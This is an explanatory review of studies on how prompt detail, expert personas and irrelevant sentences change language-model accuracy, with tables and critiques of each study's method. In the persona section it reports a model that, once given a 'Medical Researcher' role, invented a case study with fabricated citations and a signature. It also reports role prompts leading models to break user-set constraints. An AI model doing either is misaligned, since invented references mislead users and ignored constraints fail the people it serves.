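Narrow wording may make a prompt less effective even when the meaning stays the same. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026) examined prompts for requirements engineering, the part of software development that defines what a program must do. It found that more precise and technical definitions can introduce sentence structures that have this effect.

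### Removing guidance and constraints

Longer descriptions helped much more in an experiment that removed whole pieces of information. In *DETAIL Matters*, Kim (2025) had GPT-4 write 30 reasoning tasks with answers, six in each of five categories. GPT-4 then rewrote each task twice in more general terms, having been told to keep the core question but "remove guidance and constraints". The tasks averaged 124 tokens in the detailed version and 57 in the vague one.

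Kim measured specificity by perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less accurately. Perplexity averaged 45.7 for the detailed versions, 30.3 for the moderate ones and 18.9 for the vague ones, which is the expected order. But perplexity mainly measures how unusual a text is, so a garbled question about "legal atomism" would probably score high too.

When asked directly, GPT-4 answered 60% of the vague tasks correctly, 70% of the moderate ones and 83% of the detailed ones. The second model, which Kim calls o3-mini, improved more, from 34% to 51% to 68%. Kim describes it as a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but OpenAI's o3-mini is a separate, later reasoning model, so it is unclear which one produced the results. The table gives accuracy by category, in per cent.

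| Category | Vague | Moderate | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45 | 69 | 92 |
| Logic puzzles | 50 | 66 | 86 |
| Understanding code | 48 | 62 | 77 |
| Common sense | 71 | 75 | 79 |
| Decisions | 52 | 55 | 54 |

The gains are largest where a missing constraint can change the answer. For example, a train that leaves at 9:00 and travels 120 km at 80 km/h arrives at 10:30, or at 10:45 if it stops for 15 minutes. If the vague version omits the stop, 10:30 is correct for the question as written, but a grader using the original answer would mark it wrong. Kim had GPT-3.5 compare every reply with the original answer, and nobody checked whether that answer was still correct for the vague versions.

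GPT-4 could work out the answers to some of the vague tasks from the information that remained, since asking it to reason step by step raised its score on them from 60% to 72%. Still, some of the missing details would probably have helped it solve the same problem, while others determined which problem it had to solve. Kim advises treating the results only as an indication of direction because there were just 30 tasks.

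### From a bare function name to a full solution

Answers written in code are easier to check, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) introduced PartialOrderEval, which gives a model many descriptions of the same programming problem. They used 164 fairly simple Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark and 120 C++ problems from ParEval, a benchmark for scientific programming. Half of the C++ problems called for ordinary programs and half for parallel ones, which divide the work among several processors.

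The researchers first had GPT-4.1 write a detailed, step-by-step description of each problem's known solution. A smaller model then summarised it in at most 10, 25, 50, 75, 100, 150 or 200 words. The least detailed prompt contained only the function's name, its inputs and any code it needed. The researchers tested eight models and measured the share of problems for which each model's first program passed all the hidden tests.

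As descriptions get longer, the share of problems solved typically rises quickly and then flattens. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 28.0% of the Python problems with no description, 79.9% with up to 50 words and 86.0% with up to 100. On the parallel problems, the model started higher, at 48.3%, probably because names such as "prefixSum" reveal the task. Its score rose more slowly, to 80.0% with up to 200 words. It reached 96.7% with the full descriptions, compared with 66.7% with the original ParEval prompts.

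In the one exception on the Python curve, the model's score fell from 0.921 with up to 200 words to 0.860 with the full description, a difference of about ten problems out of 164. Zi and colleagues suggest that very long prompts may contain redundant material that hurts performance. But the summaries also changed the wording, and the researchers generated only one program per prompt, so length may not be the cause. On the C++ problems, this model did best with the full descriptions.

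The extra words mostly described how to solve the problem, not what the program should do. One task was to write an inverse Fourier transform, which recovers a signal from its frequencies, given a function that computes the forward transform. The solution is

inverse(x) = conj(forward(conj(x))) / N

where conj reverses the sign of the imaginary part of every number and N is how many numbers there are. The ten-word summary already mentions the forward transform, conjugation and scaling. The 25-word version gives all four steps in order, and the longer ones mainly explain why they work. This would account for a curve that soon flattens, at least on problems with such a short solution.

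Zi and colleagues wanted to know whether models do badly on specialised problems because they lack knowledge or because the prompts lack detail. The results only partly answer this, because a model that succeeds with the full description can turn the steps into working code but may not have been able to think of them itself. The researchers also edited or regenerated 25 of the C++ descriptions because Qwen2.5-Coder-14B did not do well enough with them, so that model's near-perfect scores partly reflect this selection.

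The researchers had another model label the contents of the summaries to see which details might matter. Longer summaries more often specified the inputs and outputs, covered unusual cases such as an empty list, and broke the solution into steps. The researchers did not remove these elements one at a time, so the effect of each is unknown. Some of them, such as a rule for an empty list, define what the program must do, but an outline of the steps also gives the model part of the solution.

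Length is a rough measure of detail. When the researchers kept a random 80% of the paragraphs in the full Python descriptions, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 74.7% of the problems, fewer than with a summary of at most 50 words. A much longer text may lack an essential step that a short summary of the whole solution includes. Similarly, *When More Words Say Less* (2026) found that asking models to describe images concisely made their descriptions shorter but more specific.

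### More instructions and unsuitable examples

*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (September 2026) seems at first to show that very specific prompts make answers worse. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker removed one to three sentences from stories, news reports and Wikipedia articles, then asked 20 open models to fill 9,142 such gaps, using five levels of instruction. GPT-4.1 mini rated the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency and consistency with the surrounding text, and its ratings correlated at about 0.6 with those of two human judges. The last column of the table averages five automatic measures of similarity to the missing text.

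| Level | Content of the prompt | Quality | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The text and a general instruction to fill the gap | 3.700 | 0.298 |
| 1 | Also a request to guess the missing part and mark the answer | 3.762 | 0.345 |
| 2 | Also the position of the gap and the number of sentences | 3.800 | 0.348 |
| 3 | The same information as a list | 3.781 | 0.344 |
| 4 | A similar list, with two worked examples before the text | 3.643 | 0.295 |

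From level 0 to level 2, quality improved in 16 of the 20 models, though the average gain was only 0.1 points. The number of missing sentences clarifies the task, because without it a model has to guess how much to write. Part of the gain may also have come from a formatting requirement. From level 1 on, the models had to mark where their answer began and ended, which helped the researchers' software separate it from any other text in the reply.

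Level 4 adds little information about the gap. It mainly adds two worked examples, both based on the sentence about the quick brown fox. The prompt asks the model to follow these examples, whose answers are "fox" and "brown fox". The real gaps are one to three sentences long, so the examples contradict the instruction about length. Hossain and colleagues suggest that examples draw the models' attention away from the surrounding story, but they did not test longer examples or the same list without examples.

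The layout also changed, with the text coming before the instructions at levels 1 to 3 and after them at level 4. Putting the text last may have helped with gaps at the end of a story, where average quality was 3.78 at level 2 and 3.87 at level 4. Average quality for these gaps was also high at level 0 (3.86), where the prompt also ends with the story. For gaps at the beginning, it fell from 3.80 at level 2 to 3.68 at level 4.

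The size of the drop also depends on the model. Quality was lower at level 4 than at level 3 in 18 of the 20 models. The smallest DeepSeek model's score fell from 3.316 to 2.328, while the average for ten of the larger models fell only from 3.81 to 3.76. Two of those ten, Mistral Small and the largest Gemma 2, improved.

*An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) tested code generation, varying the specificity of the instructions and the use of examples separately. More specific instructions did not consistently help. In a general-purpose model, they tended to help most when the prompt also contained relevant examples. Among models specialised in code, the larger ones more often wrote their best Java without examples, and adding examples sometimes made their programs worse.

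## Telling the model that it is an expert

Many prompting guides recommend starting with a role, such as "You are an expert in biology". Like a domain label, the role adds no facts about the subject. The reasoning is that specialists wrote some of the model's training data and are right about their own subject more often than other people. A model that writes like a specialist should therefore repeat fewer popular errors.

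Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed how models could learn this distinction from training data that isn't labeled true or false. Reliable sources tend to share other features, such as a formal style. If a model groups these sources into one "persona", it can infer from a prompt whether a reliable source is likely to be speaking and continue accordingly. To test this, the researchers trained Alpaca, an early chat model, on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of true answers to unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers instead lowered it to 10%.

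Part of this could be a habit of answering "no", since that is often the right answer to such questions. On 83 questions from another collection, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, which could be due to chance. Alpaca also received further training, so experiments with roles are needed to show whether an instruction alone can have a similar effect.

### Two early tests

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, tested Vicuna-13B, a chat model of that time, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from school to professional level. After each question, they asked which answer the model would choose if it were a certain kind of person. For a computer science question, the person could be an expert in that subject, in another scientific or technical subject, or in an unrelated one such as law.

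Vicuna did best in the role of an expert in the exact subject, next best as an expert in the wider field, and worst as an outsider. This order held in all four broad fields tested, but not in every subject. In high-school macroeconomics, the subject expert scored close to chance, about the same as the outsiders. The researchers suggest that a role makes less difference when the model cannot do the task anyway.

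*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) points out that the study had no condition without a role. The study's "neutral" roles included an average student and an average person, which may themselves lead to mediocre answers. The results therefore show that a suitable role is better than an unsuitable one, but not that it is better than none.

Zheng, Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?*, compared prompts that assign a role with prompts that only ask the question. The paper's first version, which covered three models, reported that roles improved accuracy by at least 20%. A later version with newer models reversed this conclusion, finding that most roles made no significant difference and some lowered accuracy. It tested 162 roles, from lawyer and software engineer to mother and friend, on 2,410 MMLU questions,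 using nine models from four families (Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5).

Matching the role to the question's field raised accuracy by only 0.004 over an unrelated role, or about ten more correct answers in 2,410. Picking the best role for each question would have raised accuracy considerably, but no method of choosing in advance came close to this. Most methods were barely better than picking a role at random, and for Qwen they were worse.

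Some of that unrealised gain is luck. If each of the 162 roles independently had a 2% chance of producing the right answer to a question, at least one would do so 96% of the time. The roles' answers are much more alike than this assumes, but with so many roles, some correct answers will still come from chance rather than expertise.

### Narrower experts and irrelevant details

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 27 sets of questions, with and without a role in the prompt. Expert roles raised accuracy or made no significant difference on 78–100% of the sets, depending on the model and the kind of role. Another model wrote some of the roles to suit each question, at three levels of specialisation, such as an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilisation. With these roles, Llama 3.1 70B never did significantly worse than without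 a role, and the middle level improved its accuracy on 37% of the sets. For Gemma 2 27B, the narrowest roles lowered accuracy on 22% of the sets and raised it on half as many.

The researchers also gave the models a name or a favourite colour, neither of which should affect a mathematics question. Some of these details lowered accuracy significantly in every model, in one case by almost 30 percentage points. The results are for the worst of twelve names or six colours, so they exaggerate the typical effect. Still, they suggest that some of the effect of an expert role may come from the extra words rather than the expertise they mention.

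### Lower scores on a knowledge test

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, compared role descriptions of three lengths. The longest described an expert's training, skills and habits in about 150 tokens. The middle one used about 75 tokens, and the shortest used about five, as in "You are a mathematician."

On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with the shortest version of the role and 66.3% with the longest. The middle version also did worse than the shortest. The researchers scored each question by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, so long or badly formatted answers could not have lowered its accuracy. They suggest that a role puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall, but they did not test this.

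These figures appear to be for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored slightly differently in a second set of results covering five models. In the table, MMLU scores are percentages, and writing scores, from the MT-Bench test, are out of 10. The last two models are versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

| Model | MMLU, no role | MMLU, matching role | MMLU, average of 12 roles | Writing, no role | Writing, matching role |
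|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 66.9 | 7.56 | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 8.74 | 7.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 | 7.23 | 7.46 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 6.51 | 6.73 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 35.1 | 6.78 | 6.73 |

The matching role lowered accuracy in all five models, but the loss ranged from 1.4 points for Mistral to 22.1 for Llama. Llama's score in the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. This could happen if the prompt pushed the model towards one answer letter regardless of the question. The role used for the social sciences was a "helpful assistant", because the researchers had not written a social scientist role. They used the same role for miscellaneous subjects, where Llama lost only about six points.

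Llama also lost about 14 points in both the sciences and the humanities, where the roles did match. Part of this loss may have occurred because the role replaced the message that normally opens Llama's prompts. Removing that message without adding a role lowered Llama's overall score by 4.4 points, but made little difference to Qwen2.5.

MT-Bench contains ten tasks in each of eight categories, and another model scored the answers. With the longest roles, scores rose by 0.65 for extracting information from a text, 0.60 for science and 0.40 for reasoning. They fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. Hu and colleagues conclude that roles help with format and tone but harm performance in categories that depend on recalling facts or on strict logic. Science does not fit this division well, since explaining it also requires facts. With ten tasks per category,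 most of these differences could be due to chance. Even for coding, the margins of error were 0.58 without a role and 1.0 with one.

The evidence of harm was clearer for Mistral, whose mathematics score fell from 9.05 to 6.10. One task asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a role, the model gave the correct answer of 35/36, since only one of the 36 outcomes totals less than 3. When told it was a mathematician, it counted nine such outcomes.

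When Mistral scored its own mathematics answers, however, it rated the answer written with the expert role higher in 68 of 100 comparisons. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a preference for longer, step-by-step answers, even when they are wrong. The same bias could affect other studies that use a model to judge quality.

### Deeper answers that follow fewer instructions

Users often assign a role to get a certain kind of answer, an effect that multiple-choice tests cannot measure. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, collected real requests with roles from public chatbot logs and made a copy of each without the role. They added the same one to three constraints to both versions, such as a limit of eight sentences or a ban on commas. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five turns in total.

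Software checked whether the answers met the constraints. For other qualities, a large Qwen model answered yes-or-no questions about each response, and the researchers converted its answers into scores from 1 to 5. The table's first two columns show the percentage of prompts for which the model met every constraint. The other two show how the role changed the scores for expert depth and for avoiding unsupported details, as a percentage of five points, so a rise of 19.81 means 0.99 points.

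| Model | Constraints met, no role | Constraints met, role | Change in depth | Change in avoiding unsupported details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9 | 52.4 | +19.81 | −2.45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3 | 53.4 | +18.45 | −1.60 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3 | 53.2 | +19.61 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5 | 55.6 | +19.27 | −0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4 | 58.3 | +7.70 | +0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9 | 58.0 | −0.22 | −0.95 |
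| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4 | 60.1 | +10.54 | −1.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0 | 58.9 | +1.02 | −0.84 |

In all eight models, adding a role lowered by 17 to 30 percentage points the share of prompts for which the response met every constraint. One prompt asked for a search pattern to find mentions of a thirteenth month's salary in German text and required a response without commas. Without a role, the model gave only the pattern. With the role of "analyst", it added an introduction and notes, including a remark that the pattern had no commas. The added text contained four commas, so the response broke the constraint.

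The losses were largest for constraints on the body of the answer, such as length and forbidden words, and smaller for titles and section labels. Adjusting for answer length made almost no difference, so longer answers do not explain the losses. When given a role, GPT-5.4 and a model with 4 billion weights ended up only six points apart. The outcome may therefore depend more on which constraints a role tends to break than on the model's capability.

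Depth rose clearly in six models. The small rise for Llama 3.3 could be due to chance, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not improve. Claude's scores for correctness and for completing the task properly fell by 4.6 and 4.7 points. Part of the Qwen models' gain came from longer answers. Among pairs of answers of similar length, depth rose by an average of 0.46 points, compared with 0.97 overall. The size of the gain also depended on the judge. In a check on 200 pairs, Qwen's own scores showed a rise of 0.35 points, while Claude Opus 4.8's showed only 0.05.

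In one example, a user asked for a way to detect and prevent sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the model outlined a general method for predicting risk. When the user added "as a data scientist", the answer included a warning that the large amounts of fluid normally given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. The model's weights held this medical knowledge in both cases.

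### How many unsupported details roles add

According to the abstract of the same study, roles also increase "unsupported real-world specificity", such as statistics or citations that nothing in the conversation supports. But the changes in the last column of the table range only from −2.45 to +0.91, or at most 0.12 points on the five-point scale. For two of the Qwen models, the change could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 was significantly better at avoiding such details when given a role.

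Direct comparisons support the warning better than the scores do. When a judge compared the two versions of an answer on this point, it preferred the one with the role in only 22–36% of cases, depending on the model. These comparisons cover six models, excluding GPT-5.4 and Claude. They don't show how large the difference is, because one extra doubtful figure can decide a preference. The average scores were between 4.5 and 4.9, so most answers contained few doubtful details with or without a role.

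In the Qwen models, the difference disappeared after adjusting for length. Ji and colleagues still count it as an effect of the role, because the role made the answers longer. This is reasonable for a reader who has to check the whole answer, but it does not mean that each sentence was more likely to contain an unsupported detail. The researchers also did not look up the details, so some of the unsupported ones may be true.

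In the paper's most extreme example, a user asked for a medical case study of a named woman, with references to images. Without a role, the model declined, partly because the images did not exist. When told it was a "Medical Researcher", it wrote the study, cited an article by "Smith" and "Doe" and added a doctor's signature. Its score for avoiding unsupported details fell from 5.0 to 2.6, but the 5.0 went to a refusal, which has little room for invented references. Cases like this are a real risk, even though the average change is small.

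### Advice and explanations

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions in six fields. They compared giving it no role, the role of a general expert in the field, and a more detailed role chosen from a set of 38 by one of two methods. The first method picked the role whose description was most similar to the question, and the second had another model choose from a shortlist of similar roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six qualities of the answers on a five-point scale, four of which are shown in the table.

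| Role | Accuracy | Depth | Clarity | Safety | Published average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.693 | 4.390 |
| General expert | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.626 | 4.373 |
| Chosen by similarity | 3.986 | 3.896 | 4.514 | 4.780 | 4.349 |
| Chosen from a shortlist | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.809 | 4.382 |

Every kind of role made the answers deeper but less clear, and none made them more accurate. The best condition therefore depends on how much weight each quality gets. The plain mean of the six scores is 4.33 both without a role and with the role chosen from a shortlist, so the published averages must weight the scores unequally.

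Roles chosen from a shortlist raised the published average score in medicine (from 4.394 to 4.457) and psychology (from 4.389 to 4.445). In finance, law, science and technology, answers scored highest with no role. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the type of question matters more than the field. When users wanted advice, for instance about chest pain, the same roles raised the average from 4.376 to 4.403. When users wanted an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, the roles lowered it from 4.435 to 4.319. Caution and detail are useful in advice about a symptom but can get in the way of a simple explanation. The differences are small, and the scores measure judged quality, not factual accuracy.

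### Whether roles change more than the manner of an answer

The studies seem to conflict largely because they measured different things. In open-ended answers, roles mostly increased depth, while their effect on correctness was small and uncertain. When Ji and colleagues had four models judge the same 200 pairs of answers, the Qwen and Google models rated the answers with roles slightly more correct, while the OpenAI and Anthropic models rated them slightly less correct. Selby and colleagues also found that expert roles changed some models' priors, but found no evidence that this made them more accurate.

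An exam question usually makes its field clear, as informative variable names do, so adding "You are an economist" to a question about inflation gives the model almost no new information. An unsuitable role can still mislead it, which would explain the order that Salewski and colleagues found. Chat models are also further trained on good answers, so by default they may already answer more like a careful specialist than like an average writer on the web, which would leave less for an expert role to improve.

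A role has more room to affect answers to open-ended questions, because many different answers can be true. The warning about fluids after a brain injury changed the content of the answer as well as its tone. A role can influence which stored facts an answer includes, even if it does not make the model more likely to be right when a question has a single answer.

The MMLU results of Hu and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this view. Their models wrote no answers on that test, so a change of manner cannot explain the loss of accuracy. Zheng and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU and found that most roles had little effect. The length of the longest roles cannot fully account for the difference, since even a role of about five tokens lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. The two groups also laid out their prompts differently, but neither tested whether this caused the difference in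 results.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, uses roles selectively. They trained an add-on to imitate the answers that a role had improved, and a switch that turns it on or off for each question. On Qwen2.5-7B, the switch turned on the add-on for only about 6% of MMLU questions. Accuracy stayed at 71.7%, and the writing score rose from 7.56 to 7.76.

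## Facts that bear on the answer and facts that do not

Unlike a role, detailed context usually adds facts, and the model has to determine whether each one should change its answer. One benchmark tests this by supplying texts that a model needs to answer well, and another by adding an irrelevant sentence.

### Forecasts that depend on a text

*Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) contains 71 forecasting tasks. In each, a model receives past numbers and a short text, and has to predict the next values. Most of the numbers come from public data on subjects such as traffic, electricity use, cash withdrawals and fires in Montreal. To make memorised data less useful, the researchers chose recent figures where they could and slightly altered some of the older ones.

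The researchers wrote every text by hand. When a text described a future event, they often changed the future values to match it. Other team members then checked that the text made a better forecast possible. Eleven people also rated the tasks, and they judged the text useful in 95% of their ratings.

In one task, the numbers are a city's electricity consumption. According to the text, a heatwave begins at 18:00 on 9 October 2012 and lasts about three hours, and consumption peaks at about five times the usual level. The past numbers contain no sign of this. The model has to estimate normal consumption from them, find the right three hours, multiply by about five there, and leave the other hours unchanged.

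Each model made 25 forecasts per case, which together approximate a probability distribution. The researchers scored it with a version of the continuous ranked probability score,

CRPS = E|X − x| − ½ · E|X − X′|

where x is the true value, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution, and E is the average. Lower is better. The second term gives credit for spread, so a model that is unsure scores better if its forecasts show it. Suppose consumption during the heatwave is 500 kW and the usual level is 100 kW. A forecast of exactly 100 scores 400, while one that gives 100 and 500 equal chances scores 200 − 100 = 100.

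For tasks like this one, the full score is

α · [½ · (average CRPS where the text matters) + ½ · (average CRPS elsewhere) + 10 · (penalty for breaking a stated limit)]

where α puts all tasks on the same scale. If a 24-hour forecast is perfect except for missing the three hours of the heatwave by 400 kW each, a plain average gives an error of 50. This formula gives 200 before scaling, so a model cannot do well by ignoring the text.

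The table gives the average scores of six models that wrote the whole forecast in one reply. It also counts very large errors among the 355 cases, meaning scores above 5. A score of 5 corresponds roughly to missing by five times the range of the true values.

| Model | Score with text | Score without text | Very large errors with text | Very large errors without text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.159 | 0.473 | 0 | 9 |
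| GPT-4o | 0.274 | 0.441 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.286 | 0.470 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.290 | 0.421 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.354 | 0.423 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.463 | 0.305 | 7 | 0 |

The text cut the largest model's error by two-thirds. Chronos-Large, a specialised forecasting model that takes only numbers as input, scored 0.326. Four of the six language models beat that score with the text, but only the smallest beat it without the text. The gain therefore came from the text and not from any special skill with numbers.

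Very large errors were rare in these six models, but they still affected the averages. The text caused some of these errors and prevented others. GPT-4o and the largest Llama had nearly the same average rank over the tasks, but GPT-4o's average score was much worse. Even with scores capped at 5, its five worst cases would add 0.07 to an unweighted average of 0.252. In one of these cases, the text was full of equations and included a number in scientific notation. The text was correct and relevant, but GPT-4o's forecast was far worse with it than without it.

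The forecasting method also mattered. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama forecast one value at a time, adding the text raised the number of very large errors from 1 to 18. For Qwen2.5 7B, the number rose from 35 to 107, which was 30% of all cases.

### Whether the model checks that a text is relevant

Since the texts are meant to be useful, a model can do well on this benchmark by relying on everything in them. A few tasks, however, include a fact that should not change the forecast. In one, field fires and trash fires in Montreal tend to rise and fall together, and the mayor plans to prevent field fires by having every pile of trash sprayed with water. Spraying trash does not prevent field fires, so the forecast should stay the same. GPT-4o handled this correctly in a published example, while Llama 3 8B made a very large error on a similar task.

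Williams and colleagues tested more directly how much GPT-4o relies on the figures in its prompt by asking it to forecast unemployment in an American county. Its score was 0.263 without any state figures and 0.058 with figures for the county's own state. When the researchers falsely labelled those figures as another state's, the score was 0.056, so the label did not make GPT-4o rely on them less. With figures that actually came from another state, the score was 0.197.

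The researchers conclude that the model tends to treat any information it receives as useful. But the test covered only five cases, and there was some reason to rely on the figures. Even the wrong state's figures improved the forecast, and GPT-4o may have detected that the mislabelled figures resembled the county's own history.

### A useless sentence in an arithmetic problem

By contrast, the GSM-IC benchmark, introduced in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), adds one sentence to a school arithmetic problem without changing the answer. One problem asks how old Jessica is now if she is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. The modified version adds that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. This implies that he was 14 when Claire was born,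 but it does not affect Jessica's age.

The researchers used templates to turn 100 problems into about 58,000 modified versions and tested 4,000 of them. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on code. The last column is for prompts that told the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information.

| Prompt | Original problem | Added sentence | Added sentence and instruction |
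|---|---|---|---|
| One example solved in steps | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 |
| One example split into smaller questions | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 |
| One example solved by a program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 |
| No example, "Let's think step by step" | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 |

Some of the drop in accuracy may come from how the researchers chose the problems. They kept only those that had already been solved with at least one of their prompts, so almost any change to the wording would produce some new errors. But this selection cannot explain why certain sentences caused more errors than others.

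The sentence's topic mattered most. With the first kind of prompt, accuracy was 63.1% when the sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was about something else, such as a person's shoe size. Accuracy was 68.3% when the sentence was about a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem and 76.6% when it used an unrelated name. The size of the number in the sentence mattered less, with accuracy at 70.2% when it was within a factor of ten of another number in the problem or its solution and 74.6% otherwise. With the second kind of prompt, only the topic made a large difference.

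The instruction recovered 5.4 of the 22.6 points that the first prompt had lost. Including a useless sentence in the worked example helped about as much. Taking the most common of 20 answers worked better, with 88.1% accuracy. At least one of the 20 answers was correct for 99.7% of the problems, so the added sentence made the model less likely to be right on any one attempt but rarely kept it from finding the solution at all.

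Shi and colleagues also report that Codex solved only 6 of the 100 problems whichever sentence they added. This measure is strict, because a problem had about 40 versions on average and one mistake was enough to fail it. If mistakes were random, a model with 72.4% accuracy would almost never get 40 right in a row, so the errors must have been concentrated in some of the problems.

### Later models

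Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models* that the original sentences had little effect on GPT-3.5 models, so they wrote new ones more closely connected to the problem. In a question about shirt sales, for example, the seller insists that selling an average of seven shirts a day is the best way to maximise profit. With these sentences, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 55.2%.

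*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models do well on GSM-IC however long they reason, but that irrelevant details can still distract them on much simpler questions. In one example, the user says they have an apple and an orange, then adds up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities before asking how many fruits they have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% when it reasoned at length. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much more stable.

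DeepSeek's R1 seemed to do far worse. With five distracting statements, its accuracy was 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest. But this comparison ranks several answers to the same question by length, so the long answers may be a result of confusion rather than its cause. R1's accuracy did not fall this way when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) used much harder questions in *Lost in the Noise*. They added one of three things to the prompt: a random document, a random chat history, or a text that another model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table gives percentage accuracy on AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition) and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions).

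| Model and test | Question alone | Random document | Random chat | Similar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPQA | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 78.2 | 75.3 | 65.9 | 73.2 |

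Accuracy fell in every case, but AIME has only 30 problems, so a loss of six points is about two problems. The drop of up to 80% reported in the abstract is the relative fall in a small model's harmonic mean over eleven tests. A harmonic mean depends heavily on the lowest scores, and this model's score on one test fell from 10.2 to 0.8.

Irrelevant details can still lower accuracy on school math problems in languages with less training text. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a benchmark of Bangla problems for grades 6 to 8, adding two irrelevant details lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. *DAGGER* (2026), which also used problems in Bangla, found that reasoning models lost 14 to 20 percentage points. They lost less accuracy than standard models but used about five times as many tokens. Sentences that gave quantities for people or things related to those in the question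 did the most harm.

### The tone of a patient's message

In medicine, a detail can change the advice even when it doesn't look like a new fact. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five models with ten physicians on cases that included patients' Reddit posts, summaries of cancer patients and exam questions on skin disease. For each case, they asked whether the patient should manage at home, whether they needed to see a clinician in person, and whether to order a test or referral.

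GPT-4o rewrote the cases in four ways. It swapped the patient's gender, removed all signs of gender, made the description more emotional or colloquial, or added hedging and anxiety. The researchers had already excluded cases with terms that made gender medically relevant from the gender tests. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The researchers took the majority view of three physicians on the original version as the correct answer.

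On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority answer 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%). With the emotional or colloquial version, accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15.9 for Qwen2.5-32B. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lost more than 12 points with every kind of rewriting. MedGemma, Google's medical model, lost at most 3.6 points, but it had the lowest accuracy to begin with. Most models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewriting often made this worse.

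However, changing the tone of a patient's message can also change its medical content. If the patient now sounds unsure when the pain started, the doctor has weaker evidence. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after rewriting. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Overall | Test or referral | See a clinician | Manage at home |
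|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.5 | −4.6 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.6 | −6.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −15.6 | −16.3 | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −19.5 | −12.5 | −0.7 |

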